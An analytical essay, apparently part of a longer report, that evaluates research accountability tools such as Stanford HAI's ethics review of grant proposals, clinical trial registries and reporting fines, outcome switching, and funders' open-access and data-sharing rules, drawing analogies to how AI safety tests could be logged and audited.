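Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped found the review, wanted to reach researchers who would not volunteer for it. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), he called applications for internal funding the "one point of leverage" available. James Landay, who agreed to try the idea on HAI's grants, argued that a review has the most influence at the start, before ideas become papers and products.

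Changes are certainly easier to make then. A team can recruit more low-income participants before it collects its data, but once the study is finished, it must repeat part of the work or admit the gap in its paper. Conference reviewers usually have to accept the admission. Funders also handle far fewer projects than a large conference, so their panels have time to talk to researchers.

Review at publication has advantages too. Researchers know by then what they have made, and reviewers can judge results instead of plans. Conference review also covers papers regardless of who funded the work, whereas a Stanford team can avoid HAI's review by taking company funding. Huang and Wittmayer (2026) point out that in research with communities, ethical problems often emerge after approval, as partnerships and expectations change. Similarly, an AI model may turn out to have a dangerous ability that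 nobody planned.

The founders knew about this problem. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, the political scientist Margaret Levi said they were considering ways to help researchers who discover new risks during a project. A funder could also give the researchers' original commitments to whoever reviews the finished paper, so that a review that influenced the project early on is followed by one that draws on what was learned later.

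### The first-year survey

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for at least one exchange on all the large grants and 29% of the seed grants, 16 projects in total. In 80% of the projects that went through an exchange, panellists identified risks that the researchers had not mentioned. This suggests that the panel read carefully, though a missing risk is an obvious reason to ask for an exchange.

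Bernstein, Levi and colleagues then surveyed and interviewed the researchers (*Ethics and Society Review*, 2021). Of those surveyed, 58% felt the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit future projects, although Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape.

The 95% confidence intervals, 37–77% for influence and 87–100% for willingness, fit a sample of 26 people, 15 of whom reported an influence. If the survey went to one lead researcher for each of the 41 projects, about 63% responded and 15 people did not. The share of projects with an influence would then be 37% if none of the nonrespondents felt any influence, and 73% if all of them did.

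Among respondents who had been through an exchange with the panel, 67% reported an influence. With 26 respondents, that implies that roughly half of the others did too, even though the panel had cleared their projects without asking for a reply. Writing the statement or reading the panel's comments may have been enough to change their plans. Or perhaps half of all researchers would tell colleagues that their programme was useful, whether or not it had affected their work. The survey had no control group, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

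The answers were also self-reports, and the people who designed the review ran the evaluation. "Influenced" could mean anything from a new source of data to an extra sentence in the proposal. Researchers' willingness to go through the review again is even weaker evidence, because it takes a page of writing and perhaps some correspondence, and the reward is a grant. Most importantly, nobody checked whether the researchers carried out the safeguards they had promised.

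HAI could run a much better test. It could select half of the winning seed grants at random for the full review, then ask independent experts to compare each team's papers with its original proposal, without telling them which teams had been reviewed. In a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, Stanford HAI (2024) said that staff classify the risks and mitigation strategies in every proposal. Someone could also look for those mitigation strategies in the published work from past projects.

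### A predictor of toxic chemicals

The same letter describes a project to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. The researchers realised, while using the examples in the statement instructions, that someone could use their algorithm to find poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and to set up oversight of how people used it. The panellists thought that a tool so attractive to malicious users needed stronger safeguards.

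The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily went back to the panel for more help, but the panel apparently had no ready answer either. David Magnus, a bioethicist and another founder, recalled in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers worried about misuse "had no idea of what to do".

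This concern led to two publications. The first was an article, *The Perils of Machine Learning in Designing New Chemicals and Materials* (Shankar and Zare, 2022). The second, published by a larger group in November 2024, was a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The framework recommends measures such as restricting access to models and stopping projects whose risks outweigh their benefits. HAI can now give it to other teams with similar problems.

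It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the review. The letter cites Shankar and Zare's article as part of the toxicity project's story, but HAI's 2025 account presents it as a response to a different paper, in which researchers used AI to design more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. That paper would have alarmed chemists even without an ethics panel. Neither account reports whether the toxicity team set up the oversight it promised or what became of its algorithm. The review produced guidance for later projects, but nobody has shown that the review made this tool safer.

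### Changed plans or better statements

In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) defend dialogue over compliance. They argue that only researchers are present at every stage of their work, and that relying on institutional review boards encourages researchers to treat ethics as somebody else's job. They add that there is still no strong evidence that complying with these boards protects participants. The criticism is fair, but the evidence for their own approach is no stronger.

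Unlike a checklist, a panel can ask follow-up questions. The 2024 letter gives the example of a hypothetical team that is developing software to advise doctors and promises to follow the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" them. That promise might be enough to pass a checklist, but panellists would ask how the design puts the principle into practice.

Such questions seem to have affected at least one project. Sarah Billington, an engineer, was planning buildings that sense their occupants' well-being and respond to it. The panel worried that employers might use the sensors to monitor staff, which her team had not thoroughly considered. The team expanded its research into how people want others to use their data and began considering new ways to anonymise it. Billington also argued for privacy in her next talk. However, she said her team was already discussing privacy, so some of these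 changes might have happened without the review.

The case against dialogue is that promises are easy to make. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but doesn't mention the promised safeguards. In terms of the earlier worked example, HAI's audit rate therefore appears to be zero, and a team that cares only about money would promise safeguards and then leave them out.

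A good statement has also become easier to write. Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020* gave applicants two broad prompts and a brief example. Researchers asked for more guidance, and the revised instructions include a table of common risks with a sample principle and commitment for each. Such examples helped the toxicity team notice a danger, but they would be equally helpful to a team that only wanted to sound concerned.

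Dialogue is most likely to work when researchers have to make the change before they receive the money. If a team adds an expert or redesigns its software to keep data on users' phones, the panel can see the new plan. But a promise to monitor how people use a tool after its release, like the one the toxicity team made, depends on the researchers' goodwill.

The best evidence of such goodwill is that some researchers approached the board when no grant depended on it. The toxicity team returned for advice, and The Stanford Daily reported that the board had received requests to review projects outside the formal grant process. But these volunteers were presumably among the more concerned researchers already, and the funding condition was meant to reach everyone else.

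HAI could do some checking of promised safeguards without much expense. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, winners of its large grants receive up to $500,000 in the first year, then compete for up to $2 million more with a progress report, a presentation and an interview. The selection committee could ask for evidence of the safeguards at that point. For projects with complex ethical issues, the European Research Council makes the researchers' promised mitigations part of the grant contract, as Waeiss and colleagues note. This is closer to a safety contract, but researchers may promise less if they expect the funder to enforce it.

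HAI may also be giving its panel more power. In the first year, HAI chose the proposals it wanted to fund before the panel saw them, but the 2026 seed grant call lists the ethics review's recommendations among the selection criteria. If the panel's view now affects who wins, a team that describes a serious risk honestly could lose to one that mentions only mild risks. Authors faced a similar temptation to mention only mild risks when they wrote impact statements for NeurIPS in 2020.

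### Growth at Stanford and beyond

By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth over $67 million. That is about 32 a year, fewer than the 41 in the first year. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. A panel therefore learns little from seeing that a team has mentioned bias, and has to look at what the team plans to do about it.

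Magnus called scale the biggest challenge, since reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals is very different from reviewing 40. Waeiss and colleagues fear that a larger version could become a perfunctory "ethics checklist". They suggest rewarding ethical conduct in promotion decisions and giving researchers extra money for expensive safeguards. HAI sometimes asks for less, as in its *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, which requests an ethics statement of only one to three paragraphs.

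In 2021 Landay predicted that some form of the model would start to become the norm in AI development. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has since supported the model's expansion, according to CASBS, the Stanford research centre that helps to coordinate it. The organisers have begun extending it to other fields at the university, and students in a Stanford course on designing AI have gone through a mock review. But the 2024 letter names no adopter outside Stanford, though one would have strengthened its case. Participants at a meeting that included people from Harvard and Microsoft called for more experiments with rigorous evaluation, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *How to develop new institutional arrangements to help researchers*.

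NSF could spread the practice much further. A 2022 law on GovInfo gave NSF's director until 9 August 2024 to require ethical and societal considerations in grant proposals. In late August 2024, after the deadline, NSF asked the public for advice on its duties under the law. The Stanford group suggested that applicants, who already have to describe how their work could benefit society, should also describe how it could cause harm. It also thought that adding one or two people to NSF's existing merit panels might take less time than creating a separate review. In December 2025, NSF postponed its next proposal guide to align it with new federal grant rules, according to Health Research's *NSF Policy Notice* (2026). It is unclear whether that guide contained the ethics requirement.

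## Clinical trial registries

Stanford keeps its ethics statements internal, but medical researchers have been publishing their plans for more than twenty years. Before a trial begins, its sponsor (the company, university or hospital responsible for it) should enter it in a registry, which is a searchable public database. The entry describes the treatment, the patients and the primary outcome, which is the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. The sponsor adds the results later. The US National Library of Medicine runs the best-known registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000 and began to accept results in 2008.

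The main purpose of trial registries was to stop failed trials from going unreported. If a company runs ten trials of a useless drug and publishes only the one that succeeded by luck, doctors will prescribe the drug. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* cites a 2014 review in which about half of registered studies had never appeared in a journal. Studies with statistically significant results had 2.8 times the odds of publication.

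### Journals refuse unregistered trials

In September 2004 a committee of leading medical editors, including those of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that their journals would no longer publish unregistered trials. Sponsors had to register trials starting after 1 July 2005 before enrolling the first patient. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

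This rule makes publication depend on registration, but it affects researchers earlier than a conference checklist does. A sponsor who doesn't register a trial at the start can't make up for it when the paper is ready years later, so anyone who hopes to publish in a good journal has to consider the rule before the trial begins.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, measured registrations around the deadline. Registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in five months, and new registrations rose from about 30 a week to about 220. The study had no comparison group, but it is hard to think of anything besides the deadline that would have caused such a jump then.

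Drug companies left the primary outcome blank in about a quarter of the trials they registered during those months, which left them free to choose an outcome after seeing the data. But they hid drugs behind vague names much less often than before.

The editors required only a registry entry. Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* that a sponsor can satisfy the journals without ever posting results on the registry. The rule also doesn't affect companies that don't want to publish, which is often the case when a trial has failed.

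### A law with unused fines

A 2007 US law, clarified by a 2016 regulation, requires sponsors to report results from most trials of drugs and medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not from the earliest safety studies. Sponsors must submit the results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last patient's data on the primary outcome. Since January 2017, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has required the same for trials it funds, and it can withhold grants from those who don't comply.

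Before the FDA can fine a sponsor for noncompliance, it sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily. If that fails, it reviews the case and may issue a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor then has 30 days to act before fines can begin. Fines can reach $14,724 per study per day, according to Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. Over a year, that is about $5.4 million for a single trial.

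No sponsor seems to have paid a fine for violating ClinicalTrials.gov requirements. By mid-2026, FDA's public list of ClinicalTrials.gov notices and penalties had eight notices of noncompliance, the first from April 2021, and no fines. Six of the eight entries include a response letter, dated between three and a half and ten months after the notice. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, count 232 pre-notices since 2013.

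The campaign group UAEM says the formal notices have been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply, yet the FDA sends few of them. The group petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and start imposing fines. The agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused the request on fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

In Becker's model, a $5.4 million fine that nobody ever pays has an expected cost of zero. Even so, by April 2025 sponsors had reported results for 78% of the trials on a public tracker of the law (20,039 of 25,691).

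Some sponsors would have posted results without any law, and others may not know that the fines are unused. Keyes and colleagues write that university administrators remind researchers of the fine each year when it is adjusted for inflation. The Haifa parents may similarly have been more careful about lateness before they learned that the fine was only 10 shekels. An unused fine should deter a busy professor more than a drug company whose lawyers can look up the FDA's list.

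The law also gave universities a reason to hire staff to work on trial registration and reporting. Keyes and colleagues surveyed American academic organisations in 2023 and compared the answers with a survey from 2016–17. The median number of these staff had risen from 0.08 to 0.5 full-time equivalents, and the share of organisations with a policy on reporting results had risen from 35% to 68%. Only 162 of the 249 organisations replied in 2023, so the true improvement may be smaller.

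In 2015, 44% of trials at Johns Hopkins University's medical school broke the registration or reporting rules. The school hired three people and adopted a formal policy, and by 2020 only 2% of trials broke the rules, although the number of trials had grown from 774 to 1,304. This is one of the largest improvements recorded at a single institution, and it came from making specific staff responsible for the task. The researchers may not have changed much, since staff at 46% of the surveyed organisations enter results on their behalf. Who enters the results makes no difference to a doctor looking for them, but it would matter for AI safety if the funder hoped that filling in the log would make researchers think harder about their tests.

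### Trackers that name late sponsors

The 78% comes from the website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford set it up because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. The site lists the sponsor of every late trial and how many days late the results are, ranks sponsors, and keeps a running total of the fines the government could have imposed.

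A small group can run a site that tracks overdue trial results because software can check whether results have been posted within a year of each trial's completion date. An AI safety log could be checked the same way if every safety contract stated a date by which the team would post its results. Without that date, readers couldn't tell whether a missing result was overdue or the test was unfinished.

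The effect of naming institutions is harder to determine. The medical news site STAT published the compliance figures of 40 institutions by name, and a 2020 follow-up found large gains at the same institutions. But the new regulation had taken effect in the meantime, and there was no comparable group of unnamed institutions.

In Europe, a sister site covers the EU Clinical Trials Register, where sponsors of drug trials must also post results within a year. Reporting rose from 50% in January 2018 to 84% in September 2023, according to Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*. They attribute the improvement to the tracker combined with a campaign that led politicians and others to demand change. The best evidence comes from the British part of that campaign.

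### The letters from Parliament

In 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry into missing trial results. In January 2019 its chair wrote to more than fifty universities and other public bodies, asking them to post all overdue results on the EU register by that summer. The chair said the committee would then hold a public hearing and invite persistent offenders to explain themselves, but did not threaten fines.

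Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, followed 20 universities that received large amounts of public research money.

| | October 2018 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the universities' reporting rates | 29% | 91% |
| Trials with results due | 232 | 796 |
| Due trials with results posted | 119 (51%) | 737 (93%) |

The two rates for 2018 differ because the average gives a university with one trial as much weight as Dundee, which had 61 and had reported most of them. The pooled figures in the last row describe the trials better. (Keestra and colleagues say that 74 trials were still missing results in 2021, but the figures in their own table imply 59.)

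The number of due trials also more than tripled, to 796. The tracker counts a trial as due only if its sponsor has marked it as completed. Some of the extra 564 trials will have finished in the meantime, but universities probably also corrected the status of old trials they had left as ongoing. If all 796 had been overdue in 2018, the true rate then would have been about 15%, and the improvement would be larger than it looks.

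The improvement can't be attributed to the committee alone, since campaigners and academics were pressing the same universities at the same time. But the universities reported few results on ClinicalTrials.gov, which the committee's letters didn't mention. Keestra and colleagues (2021) checked 30 British universities in October 2020 and found results there for 166 of 1,634 due trials (10%), only 26 of them posted within about a year. The two registries aren't perfectly comparable, because few of these trials were legally required to report and some may have had results elsewhere. Still, the contrast suggests that the universities were responding to the specific request they received rather than to a new conviction that results should be public.

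British sponsors as a whole also reported results more often than their neighbours. *Trends and variation in data quality and availability* looked at completed trials under a single national regulator. The United Kingdom had results for 53.8% of its 4,057 trials, while every other country with a comparable amount of research was below 40%. Those figures include companies, which received no letter, and Britain may have been ahead before the letters went out.

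Unusually, the universities improved their reporting of results more than their written policies, so an evaluator who counted only policies would have missed most of the improvement. Keestra and colleagues scored each university's policies out of 7, and the average rose only from 2.8 to 4.6. Southampton scored zero both times but had posted results for seven of its eight due trials by 2021. Imperial College London left its policy unchanged, but its reporting rate rose from 26% to 96%. It told Keestra's team that it now ran workshops and sent reminders.

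This improvement in reporting may not last. Since Britain left the EU, British sponsors can no longer enter new trials in the EU register, and the national regulator directs them to registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov, where the same universities had a poor record of reporting results.

### Forgetting and hiding

When the FDA publicised its latest reminders in April 2026, Marty Makary, then its commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, disagree. In their experience, most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who should file, and sometimes the sponsor no longer exists. The cause matters for policy because a reminder should be enough for a sponsor who forgot, but one hiding a failed drug needs a stronger reason to report.

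Franzen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Maruani and colleagues emailed a randomly chosen group of investigators in 2014 to remind them of their duty to post results. All the investigators had completed trials of drugs already on the market. Six months later, results had been posted for 24% of the trials whose investigators were reminded, compared with 14% of the others.

So forgetfulness, or something close to it, explains part of the problem, but 76% of the reminded trials still had no results. We can't tell from the experiment how many of those investigators were hiding something and how many had more urgent things to do.

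A 2023 study at the German registry found that 11% of draft trial registrations were completed within five weeks when investigators got an email, compared with 4% when they did not. Completing a draft takes much less work than preparing results, and it does not reveal whether the drug failed.

Franzen and colleagues then tried a more elaborate intervention at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. They sent 92 investigators report cards on their 155 trials, one per trial, with instructions for fixing whatever was missing. Those who answered a survey mostly liked the cards. Over the following year, six trials gained a link to their published paper, and one of these also had its results posted. The study had no control group, and some of the trials had finished up to eight years earlier, perhaps too long ago for anyone to reopen the files. Still, the cards contained much the same information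 as a public tracker, and showing it only to the investigators seems to have accomplished very little.

### The FDA's 2026 messages

On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or hadn't finished the registry's quality checks. Its internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the studies that were very likely required by law to report them. The agency described the messages as an extra chance to comply before it considered formal action.

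If the FDA's messages work as well as the 2014 emails, about 300 more trials will have results after six months. A message from a regulator may be more persuasive than one from researchers, but sponsors who have ignored the law for years may be harder to persuade. The FDA could have found out how well its messages work by writing to a random half of the sponsors first and to the rest six months later.

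Enforcement has shown little sign of getting tougher since. Makary had left the FDA by June, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, November 2026).

Even companies with strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA often report trial results late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the agency approved between 2016 and 2024. On average, sponsors took longer to report results than the one year allowed, though a few extremely late trials could account for much of the delay.

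### Why the reporting rates differ

| Trials | Registry results | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| US tracker, April 2025 | 78% | All, by the tracker's reckoning |
| FDA's internal analysis, 2026 | 70% | Very likely all |
| Seven California universities, trials completed 2014–17 | 46% | 8% of trials |
| 20 UK universities, EU register, 2021 | 93% | All, under EU rules |
| 30 UK universities, ClinicalTrials.gov, 2020 | 10% | Almost none |

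The difference between 78% and 46% does not measure the effect of the US law. Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025), who report the California figure in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, warn against reading it as a measure of legal compliance. The law required results from only 92 of the 1,091 trials they studied, and only two of those 92 were both overdue and primarily a California university's responsibility.

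The two groups also differ in other ways. The California trials are older, and most finished before the current regulation applied. More than half tested things like devices and behavioural treatments, which don't go through the usual drug-testing phases. Malički and colleagues also included trials that other institutions ran if a named investigator was from a California university. A trial with no results in the registry may still have results elsewhere. About 69% of the California trials had a journal article, and 81% had reported results in some form within five years.

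The tracker's count also differs from the FDA's, though both are meant to cover trials under the same law. The tracker's 2025 count found 5,652 trials without results, compared with about 3,000 in the FDA's mailing. The tracker covers trials with results due since January 2018, while the FDA doesn't say which years it included. Both counts also rely on guesses about which trials the law covers, because the registry has no field for it.

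The table suggests that researchers rarely post results on a registry when nobody requires them to. It can't be used to estimate the law's effect, which would require comparing similar trials that finished just before and just after the law began to apply to such trials.

### Late and missing registrations

Posted results are useful in themselves, so a rise in the posting rate from 51% to 93% is an improvement. But registries were also meant for preregistration, which requires an entry that exists before the trial starts, names a specific outcome and is easy for readers to find.

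Many trials are registered late. Among the California trials, 64% were registered on time, even under the lenient standard of Malički and colleagues, who accepted any registration in the month the trial began. The share ranged from 29% at UC Irvine to 74% at UC San Francisco. It rose with the year of completion, from 52% for trials that finished in 2014 to 71% for the most recent ones.

Journal editors have been lax about requiring registration. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 trials published in leading general and specialist journals in 2008. They found no registration for 89, and only 147 had been registered with a clear primary outcome before the trial ended. Some of the specialist journals may never have adopted the 2005 rule, but prominent journals evidently published trials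 without usable registry entries.

Readers need the registration number to check a published trial against its registry entry, but Malički and colleagues found it in the text of only 45% of the California journal articles. Printing the number takes one line, and an editor could require it without reading the rest of the paper.

### Switched outcomes

Suppose researchers register a heart drug trial whose primary outcome is death within a year. The drug makes no difference to deaths, but patients who take it spend fewer days in hospital. If the researchers present hospital days as the main result, they have switched outcomes. As with an AI team's hidden test runs, testing a useless drug on ten independent outcomes at a 5% threshold gives about a 40% chance of at least one apparent success.

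Mathieu and colleagues compared the registered and published primary outcomes of the 147 adequately registered trials and found discrepancies in 31%. They could judge the effect of the discrepancy in 23 trials, half of those affected, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. If researchers had changed outcomes for innocent reasons, such as a test that proved impractical, we would expect a more even split.

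Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared reported outcomes with prespecified ones in every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks. They found undeclared changes serious enough to need a correction letter in 58 of 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The journals had publicly endorsed the standards that the papers broke, and anyone could have made the comparison in an afternoon before publication. Outsiders could use the log to detect switched outcomes, but the journals that could have punished the switching often chose not to.

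Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared registry results with journal articles for 94 late-stage trials and found at least one discrepancy in 74%. This figure overstates the problem because it includes differences in the patients' average age and cases in which the two sources couldn't be compared, such as when the paper listed side effects by type and the registry gave only a total.

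The two sources disagreed on the primary outcome in 20 of the 94 trials. In 19 of these, they named the same outcome but gave different numbers, and in the other, they named different outcomes. The 74% therefore doesn't measure how often outcomes were switched. Talebi and colleagues compared the paper with the results in the registry, not with the original plan, so they would have missed a sponsor who switched the outcome in both places. The reporting of serious side effects is more worrying. The two sources clearly agreed for only 44% of the trials that reported them in both, and a doctor can't easily tell which one to believe.

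ClinicalTrials.gov lets sponsors edit their entries but keeps the old versions, so readers can see when an outcome changed. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* uses this history to study randomised trials at German university hospitals. It compares successive versions of each entry, then compares the latest version with the paper reporting the trial's results.

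### Trials that never officially end

A sponsor can also avoid a deadline by never reporting that the trial is over. The 2021 study of British universities found 687 entries with inconsistent information, compared with 3,034 registered trials in total. Some were listed as "ongoing" despite a completion date in the past, some had an unknown status, and others were ongoing with no completion date. A tracker that looks for completed trials without results will miss all these entries.

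Neglect probably explains most of these entries, because nobody updates the form when a trial ends with a doctoral student's departure. But neglect also benefits the university, since an administrator who correctly marks ten old trials as finished immediately adds ten overdue results to its record. Encouragingly, British universities apparently made these updates anyway, under pressure from the committee.

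The remedy is to flag any entry whose expected completion date has passed, whatever its status, as Keestra and colleagues' tool does. In an AI log, a training run due to finish in March but still listed as "in progress" in September should count as late until the team explains the delay.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

If registration stops researchers from picking their best outcome, fewer trials should report success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) tested this in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

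Chance is very unlikely to explain such a gap. Kaplan and Irvin also checked two other explanations. The share of trials comparing a treatment with a placebo had not changed, and industry-funded trials were no more likely to succeed than the rest.

The study's most persuasive finding is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in up to 14 trials (56%), almost exactly the rate before 2000. This is what we would expect if the drugs were no worse than before and the only change was that researchers had lost that freedom.

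However, successful trials might have become less common even without a registry. Heart patients received much better routine care by the 2000s, including statins to lower cholesterol, so a new drug had less room to improve on it. Comparing the drug with a placebo doesn't remove this problem, because patients in the placebo group also take statins. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first.

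Kaplan and Irvin can't separate these explanations from registration. ClinicalTrials.gov didn't exist until 2000, so all of the later trials were registered there and none of the earlier ones could have been. They also checked whether a trial was registered before publication, not before it began. Large heart trials take years, so many of those published soon after 2000 must have started in the 1990s, before their researchers could register them. The drop also came before the journals' 2005 rule and the 2007 law. It may reflect a general tightening of standards for large trials that included the registry.

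A comparison from psychology avoids the problem of conditions changing over time. Some journals offer "registered reports", in which editors review the plan and agree to publish before anyone has results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of sampled ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, against 44% of registered reports (*An Excess of Positive Results*). Researchers may choose this format for ideas they doubt, which would exaggerate the difference, but the gap of 52 points is large enough that the format may also have an effect.

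Registered reports also change researchers' incentives. Researchers running an ordinary trial still want a positive result because it is easier to publish, and the registry only makes cheating more visible to the few people who look. With a registered report, the journal has already agreed to publish the study, so a null result does the researchers little harm. An AI conference could do the same for safety tests by accepting our team's paper based on its 400 prompts and its plan for using them, before anyone knows how often the model refuses.

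## Grants withheld for breaking rules: open access, data sharing and biosafety

Registered reports change what researchers stand to gain, and funders can also penalize researchers by withholding money if they break the rules after a grant has begun. Stanford's ethics panel acts earlier, before the university releases the grant. The threat of losing money seems to work better when the funder can easily detect a breach. Anyone can check online whether a paper is free to read, but finding out whether researchers will share their data takes weeks of emails, and researchers may not know that an experiment is dangerous until someone has done it.

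### Open access

A paper is open access if anyone can read it without paying. Researchers can publish in a journal that makes the paper free, or deposit a copy in a public repository such as PubMed Central, which the US government runs for medical research. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity and one of the world's largest research funders, had open-access rules for years before they punished anyone for breaking them. In 2012 both announced they would begin to withhold grant money.

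According to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open-access policy* (2014), Wellcome's compliance rate rose from 55% in March 2012 to 69% in April 2014, and NIH's rose from 75% to 82%. The share of noncompliant papers fell by roughly 30% at both funders. Wellcome withheld 63 payments in a year. NIH had delayed some awards since July 2013 but didn't know how many.

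Neither funder would name the researchers it had punished, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Techdirt's *Do Nature's Publishers Even Read Their Own Articles About Open Access?* (2014). So if the sanctions did cause the improvement, public shaming contributed little.

Open access is close to an ideal case for tying funding to compliance. Suppose it takes a researcher an hour, worth $100, to deposit a paper, and she would lose $10,000 if her funder noticed that she hadn't. The funder then needs to check only one paper in a hundred to make depositing worthwhile. She also can't easily fake compliance, because anyone can check whether the paper is open. She could leave an undeposited paper off the list she gives her funder, but most researchers want credit for their papers.

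The figures still don't prove that the threat worked, because neither funder had a comparison group and open access was spreading anyway. Winter, in *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada*, notes that compliance at four British research councils rose by 20% or more between 2009 and 2016. If that means percentage points, the councils gained about three points a year or slightly more. Wellcome gained about seven a year after announcing its sanctions, which looks faster than the general trend. NIH gained seven points in total, and if that also took two years, its yearly gain was hardly larger than the councils'.

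### Twelve funders compared

In 2018, Larivière and Sugimoto identified about 1.3 million papers covered by the open-access rules of 12 funders in North America and Europe (*Do Authors Comply when Funders Enforce Open Access to Research?*, *Nature*). About two thirds were free to read. The rate was around 90% for NIH and Wellcome but about 23% for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

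The gap of 67 points can't all be credited to enforcement, because these funders pay for very different research. Wareham reports in *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* that compliance was almost complete in biomedicine, clinical medicine and health research, and lower in the social sciences, chemistry and engineering. NIH and Wellcome mostly fund the first group, whereas a historian in Canada may not be used to depositing papers or have colleagues who do.

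Larivière and Sugimoto argued that discipline mattered less than the funder, because compliance within a discipline varied by funder. Comparing the Canadian funders provides a rough check of this.

| Funder | Main subjects | Papers free to read |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and Wellcome | Medicine and biology | About 90% |
| Canadian Institutes of Health Research | Medicine and health | About half, within a year of publication |
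| Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (Canada) | Science and engineering | About a quarter, within a year |
| Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (Canada) | Social sciences and humanities | About a quarter, within a year |

The second row is the fairest comparison with the first because both concern medicine, and the gap between them is about 40 points instead of 67. Even 40 is probably too large, because Canadian rules give researchers 12 months to make a paper free to read, so some of the missing papers were not yet late.

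Several differences between the funders could explain the rest of the gap. Canadian researchers accept open access as a condition of their grants, and the funders can in principle treat a violation as a breach of research conduct. But Winter found it unclear what happens to researchers who ignore the rule. NIH and Wellcome also require researchers to include links to the free versions of their papers in final reports. The Canadian health funder asks for links to papers too, but the consequence of leaving them out is also unclear.

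Convenience also affects compliance. Many medical journals deposit NIH-funded papers in PubMed Central, so an author can comply without doing anything or even knowing the rule. These deposits help readers and raise the compliance rate, but they are not evidence that the threat of losing funding changed what researchers do. Canada's version of the repository received only 4% of the studies supported by the country's health funder and went offline in February 2018, so opening a repository was evidently not enough to make researchers use it.

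Timing probably matters too. Larivière and Sugimoto found higher compliance when funders required researchers to deposit a paper at publication instead of later, probably because the researchers were still working on the project. NIH has since tightened its deadline. For papers accepted from July 2025 onwards, authors must submit the manuscript on acceptance, and it becomes free to read on the day of publication, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes. It would also be easier for our AI team to post a checkpoint on the day it saves the file than to find the file two years later.

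EASE's *One-third of authors do not comply with OA rules* (2018) adds that Larivière and Sugimoto wanted more research into why scientists do or don't comply. As with late trial results, some scientists may have forgotten to deposit their papers. A journal that deposits every paper itself solves the problem for them, and also for those who would never have bothered.

### Promises to share data

Funders and journals also want researchers to share the data behind their papers so that others can check the analysis. This is harder to enforce, because an author can write that her data are "available on request" and nobody learns whether that is true until somebody asks.

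Several groups have asked researchers for the data behind their published papers. In *The Poor Availability of Psychological Data for Reanalysis*, Wicherts, Borsboom and colleagues (2006) requested data from 141 papers in American Psychological Association journals, whose authors had signed a form agreeing to ethical principles that include sharing data for reanalysis. After six months and more than 400 emails, only 38 authors had shared any data.

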